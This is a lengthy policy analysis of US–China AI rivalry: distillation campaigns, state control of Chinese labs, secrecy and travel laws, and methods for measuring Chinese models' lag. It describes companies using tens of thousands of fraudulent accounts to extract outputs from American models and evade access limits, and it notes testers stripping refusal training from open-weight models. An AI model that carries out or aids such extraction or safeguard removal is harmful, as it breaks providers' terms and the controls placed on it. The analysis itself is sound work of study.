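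None of these cases shows the weights of an American frontier model reaching China. This is limited reassurance, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, found no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but considered it unlikely because secondary signs were missing. It added that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. An outsider who sees few cases therefore cannot tell whether thefts are rare or usually go undetected.

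### Distillation

Chinese companies have done much more of their copying through American labs' products. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies in late 2025 or early 2026. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot was responsible for over 3.4 million of the exchanges, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, and Anthropic attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April 2026, White House science adviser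 Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The fullest official account so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public advisory published on 8 September by the NSA (which intercepts foreign communications), CISA (which protects civilian networks) and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, and of getting around American limits on who may use the models.

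| Chinese company | Period | American models named | What the copying was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | The Qwen family |
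| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies are much vaguer about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this awareness is an inference, and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns. Beijing almost certainly knew of the practice after Anthropic's public accusations in early 2026, whether or not it had ordered it.

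China rejected the accusations within a day or so. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called them groundless, threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies over distillation, and described it as "a common practice" among AI companies everywhere, including American ones. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, according to its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

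Elon Musk has testified that his own company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, which supports the ministry's point that distillation is common. But the embassy and the ministry did not address the specific claims about accounts and models, and distillation can break a supplier's terms even if it is common.

Some of those specific claims are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before some of the listed models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Two others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek kept updating both under the same names. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could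 use without evading any restrictions. These problems don't refute the main charge, which the American companies had made independently, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry in the lists.

Distillation on this scale is also mild evidence against the theft of weights. A company that had Claude's weights could run Claude on its own machines as often as it liked without Anthropic knowing, so it wouldn't need thousands of fake accounts. However, Chinese intelligence might have stolen weights and not shared them with the companies.

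### How much of China's progress is copied?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because a company can copy a great deal and still owe most of its success to other things.

The dispute over Kimi K3 is the best test so far. Moonshot presented this open-weight model on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including some in programming, and trailed only the strongest American models, including Claude Fable 5. A few days later Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). He published no evidence, and several researchers complained about this to Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’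 by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research organisation, objected that nobody could collect that much data, train a model on it and release the result in the two weeks after Fable opened to the public on 1 July. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* reports his objection along with a broader one from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert thinks that distillation matters less and less, because it passes on a model's style more than its most advanced abilities. If distillation were enough, he added, everyone could build a K3. He argues that reaching Fable's level takes reinforcement learning on a huge scale, which would be too slow and expensive to do through a competitor's paid service.

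Some evidence supports Kratsios. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. That suggests K3's training data included Claude's writing, though not necessarily Fable's. Dir.bg's *Разследване* notes that older Claude models may have contributed, which fits Anthropic's February complaint. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable's answers. But Moonshot could have used them in a last round of adjustment in early July, a stage at which a fairly small amount of good data can make a noticeable difference.

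British and American government testers jointly evaluated K3 and found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This is what we would expect if Lambert's argument is right. The gap may also arise because American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, and a distiller can copy only the answers a model gives.

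Copying also seems to play a limited part, at least in the early stages of training, because they use so much data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Copied answers could matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use far less data to teach a model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples.

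Graylin goes further, arguing that the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation is hard to justify. He writes that researchers in China produce more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. These figures show that China has the people to make its own advances, but not where a particular model got its abilities. Hancock makes a similar point about Moonshot's staff, including a co-founder who studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He thinks Chinese progress would slow but continue if American models stopped improving.

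Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money, but it probably does not account for most of what their models can do. Espionage is harder to judge because a successful theft would leave less of a trace.

Distillation adds little to what the public already knows about American progress. A company that asks Claude millions of questions will learn about its strengths and weaknesses in more detail than a reader of the system card would. But it will learn almost nothing about the models Anthropic has trained and not released, or about how much of Anthropic's research Claude now does.

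### What the accusations reveal about American intelligence

The American side can learn something about the Chinese companies from distillation, because each request passes through an American company's computers. Anthropic told Fox News that it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It could also see that the customers concentrated on Claude's most advanced abilities, such as complex reasoning and coding. Graylin notes that Chinese developers of open-weight models can't learn about American labs in the same way, because they cannot track how those labs use their models.

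The agencies seem to know more than these records would show. They state which American models were distilled into which Chinese ones, and that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own internal programming. According to SecureWorld, MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Kratsios described an internal platform at Moonshot, and claimed that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. An American lab's customer records might reveal MiniMax's switch to the new model, but not which servers Moonshot had. If Kratsios was right about the servers, Washington has other sources on at least one leading Chinese lab, perhaps as ordinary as a supplier who shared information.

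The United States has not shown that it can see into the Chinese government as clearly as into Chinese AI companies. Three agencies, including one whose job is to intercept foreign communications, could name the version of Claude that StepFun had copied, but they said only that Beijing "likely" knew about the copying.

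## How state-directed and how secretive is Chinese AI?

Whether the state decides what Chinese AI labs work on is a separate question from whether outsiders can find out about that work. NASA ran the Apollo programme for the American government and broadcast the moon landing live. Hedge funds guard their trading methods without any government's help, and DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, grew out of one. Many American officials nevertheless describe Chinese AI as an arm of the state that outsiders cannot see into, as if state direction made secrecy inevitable. American agencies have said only that Beijing "likely" knew about the labs' distillation campaigns. If Beijing ran the labs, it would have known from the start, and the agencies would hardly have needed that qualification.

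### Who owns and pays for the labs?

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which supplied about $420 million and access to a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek held no fundraising round until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang had held nearly 90 per cent of the company and put in about $3 billion himself. The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in around $150 million, though its plans had at one point included leading the round. Its contribution was about 2 per cent of the money raised and, at that valuation, about 0.3 per cent of the company.

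The state fund got better terms than the other outside investors. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year wait before they can sell, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not immediately verify. The state fund invested directly, with votes and no lock-up. It cannot outvote Liang, but officials now have a reason, as shareholders, to ask him questions.

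DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised roughly 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the biggest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested. The state's stake in DeepSeek is probably growing, though it started from almost nothing.

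The other leading labs vary in how closely they are tied to the state. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies with shareholders around the world, and Moonshot raised much of its early money from Alibaba and venture capital firms. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has closer ties to the state. It grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and in March 2025 it took money from city-owned investment funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. State funds also hold 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Those subsidiaries run media services, which suggests that officials wanted a say over content more than over AI research.

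The state also helps to provide compute. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes Eastern Data Western Compute, a programme that Beijing launched in February 2022 to process data from the crowded east in western regions with cooler weather and plentiful renewable power. The programme has eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres, and by 2024 it had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment. Hanso counts DeepSeek's R1, which ran on the cluster at Wuhu, among the programme's achievements. But anyone can download and run R1, so running it at Wuhu does not show that the state helped to train it.

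Chinese cities offer companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. That could sustain a start-up, but divided among the city's AI companies it would pay for very little frontier training.

### What can the state demand?

Officials can have power over a company without owning shares in it. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessment mostly covers content. A company has to show that its model refuses politically forbidden questions and that its training data is clean. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering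 them to the public, so a Chinese lab could begin an intelligence recursion without registering anything.

The Communist Party also has members inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and by its own count 73 per cent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In state-owned firms, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Party organisations in private firms have no such formal role, and many spend their time on study sessions and recruitment. They give the party a channel into a lab, but outsiders don't know how much technical information passes through it.

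Beijing's strongest power on paper comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the law lets Beijing obtain DeepSeek's user data without the legal process that other countries would require. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but the companies can contest the demand in court and in public, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone. DeepSeek would be very unlikely to resist Beijing in this way.

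A Chinese lab would probably have to give the security services whatever they asked for, but the services don't necessarily choose the lab's research or know what to ask for.

### The argument over control

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the competition between the two countries, describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. The party clearly has jurisdiction, but the essay offers little evidence of control. It notes that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks. It also argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the party would have had first access. That is a reasonable guess, given China's intelligence law. The military purchases are weaker evidence of control, because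 an army can use an open-weight model without the developer's help or knowledge. Anthropic also competes with these labs and wants Washington to further restrict their access to chips.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official made a more direct accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and its suppliers. DeepSeek engineers working for the army would be a real tie, but the official published no evidence of this, and a tender may mention DeepSeek only because the contractor has to install its free model. On 20 October 2026, the United States banned DeepSeek from federal agencies' computer systems.

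DeepSeek's critics in Congress rely more on its connections. The company is based in a state-subsidised innovation zone in Hangzhou, Liang studied under a professor whose research has military applications, and researchers found code on DeepSeek's login page that links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The China Mobile link is a good reason not to type secrets into DeepSeek's chatbot, but these connections are poor evidence that the state runs the lab. Plenty of Silicon Valley companies have similar connections to the US government, such as founders who studied under professors with Pentagon grants.

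Researchers who study Chinese policymaking tend to see a more disorderly system. Jeffrey Ding, now at George Washington University, argued in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that ministries, companies, universities and local governments each pursue their own interests in the name of the national AI plan. Z.AI's three city investors fit this description, since each city wanted a share of the same promising company. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that scholars and companies, as well as party leaders, shaped China's AI rules. Tencent, for instance, helped popularise "deep synthesis" as a more respectable name than "deepfakes", and regulators later adopted the term for AI-generated media. Kyle Chan and colleagues, in the RAND report *Full Stack* (2025), found state support at every level of the industry, from chips to applications, but concluded that private technology firms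 were driving most of the growth.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* overstates the distance between Chinese AI companies and the military when it says that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". In January 2025 the US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise that military. The security services are also customers, at least indirectly. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports Anthropic's finding that engineers building a case-management system for a city's police were using DeepSeek.

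The clearest examples of state direction concern chips and deals. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, Beijing could persuade its most famous lab to try something costly, but the lab could stop when it didn't work. Officials were much firmer when Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. They ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. The public evidence suggests that Beijing can stop a lab from doing almost anything but has much less control over what the lab discovers.

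### What has Beijing made secret?

The secrecy is easier to document because much of it is in published law. A revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023. It widened the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security and interests, but does not define those interests. A revised State Secrets Law followed in May 2024. It requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. It also restricts where people who have handled state secrets can work and travel for a period after they leave the job.

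Foreign researchers lost access to information they had been using. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from collections that included dissertations and conference papers. Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving some foreign clients details from company registers. That May, state television accused Capvision, a consultancy that connected foreign clients with Chinese experts, of helping those clients obtain sensitive information, and police visited several of its offices. An American analyst would have found it harder in 2023 than in 2022 to look up a lab's shareholders or pay to talk to a former engineer, and the engineer would have been taking a serious risk.

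In May 2026, the Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. In 2025, the authorities had reportedly only advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms this way, but extending the practice to private companies was unusual. Officials were choosing people individually for their importance to the country, whatever their rank.

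*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Executives are less likely to defect if their families stay in China. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many employees the restrictions cover.

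The government has published separate rules on exit bans, which came into force on 15 September. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they endanger China's "industrial or technological security" or break its rules on technology exports. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who warned that outsiders won't know how broadly China means to apply the rules until it has used them.

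The companies also keep quiet by choice. Anthropic's essay reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Secrecy laws don't explain this, since the same companies publish their scores on mathematics and programming tests. They may not have run the safety tests, or they may have seen no advantage in releasing the results, but either way foreign governments don't get the information.

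### Do ties to the state hide a lab?

A state-backed lab is harder to spy on. The security services can vet its staff and warn it about foreign hackers. They can watch its employees in ways that American law would not allow, as Arnold stresses. They can also stop a researcher from leaving China, where a foreign intelligence officer would have great difficulty meeting her. An American lab has to arrange most of its own protection, and OpenAI did not tell the FBI when a hacker got into its staff forum in 2023.

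But officials also have to spend money, instruct one another and claim credit, which leaves records. In 2021 China published a three-year plan for data centres with a national target of 200 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). It asked data centres to fill at least 60 per cent of their racks and to send data with a delay below 20 milliseconds. The government has also published a map of the hubs and clusters in Eastern Data Western Compute. Hanso could follow the programme's growth through official notices, from its first appearance in a planning document in March 2020. No American company has published anything similar, because no American company or agency plans computing for the whole country.

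The 2023 restrictions are evidence that such records were useful. In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had limited foreign access to Chinese databases partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had based studies on them. The restrictions did not end this research. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET analysed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related defence contracts that Chinese buyers had published in 2023 and 2024.

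Official plans can mislead as well as inform. Local leaders get credit for building data centres, whether or not anyone uses them. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's new computing capacity was idle. An American analyst who added up the announced capacity would have greatly overestimated the computing power available to the labs.

Some of the best information about Chinese labs is available because they need private capital. Before Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to publish prospectuses, much as Anthropic did later in the year. The Standard reports that DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. If the state fully funded these companies, they would have no investors to inform, and foreigners would know less about their finances.

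### Does Beijing know what its labs are doing?

In September 2026 China's internet regulator seems to have learned from an American company how two Chinese labs were handling their customers' data. On 10 September, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, which alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had gone beyond ordinary distillation by passing their own customers' requests to Claude and training on its answers. People who thought they were using a Chinese model had sometimes been sending their data to the United States. Anthropic's examples included data for checking a person's movements against Chinese police records, and footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some near military facilities.

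The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the CAC summoned all seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) relays that officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff to find out how serious the leaks were. The officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

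This is hard to reconcile with close supervision. A government that controlled DeepSeek day to day would not have let it send police data to a company in San Francisco, or needed to send officials to ask about it. However, Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that neither company has commented and that her outlet has not verified the story. Some officials may also have known already and acted only when the matter became embarrassing, a few days before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Even so, the regulator probably lacked basic facts about how two of the country's leading labs handled sensitive data. It could still easily have known that Chinese companies were copying Claude, as the American agencies suspect.

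Beijing could quickly learn a great deal from Chinese AI labs if it decided to ask. It evidently knows which researchers matter most, since it has chosen which ones to keep in China. But the laws only require labs to answer the questions that officials think to ask.

Washington may be no better informed about its own AI companies. Harris and Harris argued that Beijing might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government did. If both governments know only part of what their own companies are doing, a spy in a Chinese ministry would be a poor substitute for one inside DeepSeek. A promise from Beijing that no Chinese lab was attempting a recursion would also be less reliable, because even sincere officials might not know.

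### Commercial labs and secret projects

Almost all of this evidence concerns companies that sell products and raise money. Foreigners know who founded them, roughly who owns them and which models they have released, and can download and test many of those models. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies hide their unreleased models and their methods from competitors. China's secrecy laws and travel restrictions keep more hidden, and the state adds to them each year.

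Foreigners know far less about what the Chinese military or the security services might be building for themselves. The contract notices that CSET collected cover only the public part of military purchasing, and a classified project would not advertise for bids. China has already partly concealed its progress in supercomputing. By 2021 it was running at least two machines that foreign experts believed to be among the fastest in the world, and it entered neither in the international ranking. Outsiders learned about them largely from scientific papers and specialists' contacts, but the engineers on a secret AI project would have orders not to publish.

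No public evidence shows that China has a secret project at the frontier. Such a project would need many of the advanced chips that Chinese companies already say they lack, as well as researchers, most of whom work for those companies. Hendrycks expected missing researchers to reveal such a project, but China's travel restrictions make that signal less reliable. A leading DeepSeek engineer who stops appearing at foreign conferences may have joined a military programme or may have failed to get permission to travel.

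## What can the United States learn about Chinese AI?

American analysts can download many of China's best models and run them on their own computers, while Chinese analysts can't do this with the best American models. To learn about work that Chinese labs have not released, American analysts rely on chip sales data, satellite images, scientific papers and whatever American spies can obtain.

### Testing downloaded models

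A closed model runs on its developer's computers. Outsiders send it questions and get answers back, and the developer can record the questions, block some of them or withdraw the model. OpenAI may therefore refuse access to a tester in Beijing who wants to know how well GPT-5.5 can hack, and if she does get access, her results will reflect OpenAI's restrictions as well as the model's ability. American officials can ask the developers for help. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares a Chinese model with GPT-5.5 and two Claude models whose outer safeguards were off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

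CAISI could test the Chinese model without such help because it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced the published scores of the developer, Z.AI, on two tests to check that it had set the model up properly. Z.AI could not see CAISI's questions or swap in a different model during testing. Testers can also remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests, although CAISI did not do so here.

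Chinese labs often publish a technical report with the weights. Moonshot released one for Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, together with key parts of the infrastructure it had used for training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Outsiders can use such reports to work out how much compute a model took. Training requires about six operations per token for each parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

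6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of models and marks it "confident". It gives 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro ("likely") and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 ("speculative"), and it has no estimate for most recent American models. Outsiders therefore know more about training compute at the leading Chinese labs than at the American ones. They still have to trust the developer about the number of training tokens, which the weights do not reveal. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use far more compute than the final run.

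### How many months behind?

Testers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They find an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and compare the release dates.

Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models on average. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. This is a generous standard, and when Epoch required the open model to have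 the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American, but the strongest open models that spring came from Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.AI.

CAISI found a longer delay of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined them with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

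p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only about two months behind. The company chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, V4 scored 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker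 than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Overall, CAISI found it about level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older than GLM-5.2. Developers everywhere have reason to tune their models for well-known tests, so a government that wants to judge those models accurately needs some tests of its own.

CAISI belongs to a department that also promotes American technology, so its evaluations could favor American models. At least for hacking, its findings can be checked against those of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

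UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so China's open models seem to have narrowed the gap. Kimi K3 narrowed it further in July, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, but TechInformed reports that the leading American models averaged 28.5.

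That progress may not have lasted. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. UK AISI had warned that it could not predict from its summer result whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Four to eight months is a fair summary of these results, but a lag measured in months depends on the pace of American progress as well as the gap in ability. If American labs doubled their pace, a Chinese model with the same shortfall in ability would appear half as many months behind. An official in Washington who watched only the number of months might think that China was catching up when in fact American progress had sped up.

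### What a release leaves out

A released model shows only the minimum its lab is capable of. The lab may have a better model in training or in private use, and outsiders may not get the best out of the released one. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because its staff did not spend time adapting their tools to each one.

The evidence is also old by the time the United States gets it. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model that matches what American companies had released eight months earlier, but the lab had finished it three months before release. When the lab finished the model, it was only five months behind the public American models. American labs also hold models back, for up to four months in the case of the Anthropic models that METR studied, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the public one. The US government can ask American companies how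 long they hold models back, but it has to guess how long Chinese labs do.

Analysts cannot tell from the weights how much of a lab's research is done by AI. MiniMax offered a rare clue in March 2026, when it announced that its M2.7 model could do 30 to 50 per cent of the work in its reinforcement learning research. No outsider has checked that claim, and it cannot be compared with Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research, because MiniMax did not use the same scale. An American analyst can test how well M2.7 writes research code, but cannot learn from the model whether MiniMax's engineers still supervise it.

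### Do Chinese labs still release their best models?

Most of the leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, though some withheld models in the spring of 2026. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud service, and Z.AI did not release the weights of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to money. Chinese labs cannot raise the tens of billions of dollars that American labs spend, and it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download.

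Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, doubted that Alibaba's turn away from open models was typical, and events over the summer mostly supported her. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, on 3 August and promised to publish the weights the following week. The main exception is ByteDance, which runs China's most popular chatbot and has generally kept its strongest models closed.

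The closed models that Chinese companies sell do not seem to be much better than the open ones. In Epoch AI's spring figures, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, a difference well within the margin of error. American testers can also pay to use most closed Chinese models, although they face the same restrictions as a Chinese tester of GPT-5.5.

The Chinese government may still stop companies from releasing open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source but also demanded that AI be secure and controllable (Webster, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that Chinese policy has long included both goals without ranking them, though some observers took the speech to mean that Beijing had settled on openness. Earlier that month, officials had talked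 to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

China followed with draft export rules on 16 October. According to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, a model would need export permission if it used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or placed in the world's top ten on certain rankings, which the draft does not name. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, exceed the size limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and used about a tenth of the compute threshold, so only the ranking test could cover it. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and cloud services.

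It is unclear how many models the rules would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says they would cover models trained on "important data" only if the models also pass the size or ranking test. "Important data" is an official category for information whose leak might harm national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the data test and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control, which would cover many more models. The Straits Times also reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports could get automatic licences, so Beijing is probably not planning to stop open releases this winter. But China is expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year, according to an anonymous source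 quoted in The Standard. Officials could then stop a release by withholding a licence.

American testers would lose most of their best evidence if that happened. They would also struggle to tell whether a silent lab had nothing new to show or had made a breakthrough it was forbidden to disclose.

### Counting chips

The United States can observe Chinese compute partly through its own companies. Nvidia reported about $17 billion in revenue from China in its financial year to January 2025, and since then the US government has required licences for the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. American officials can know how many chips each buyer received through legal sales.

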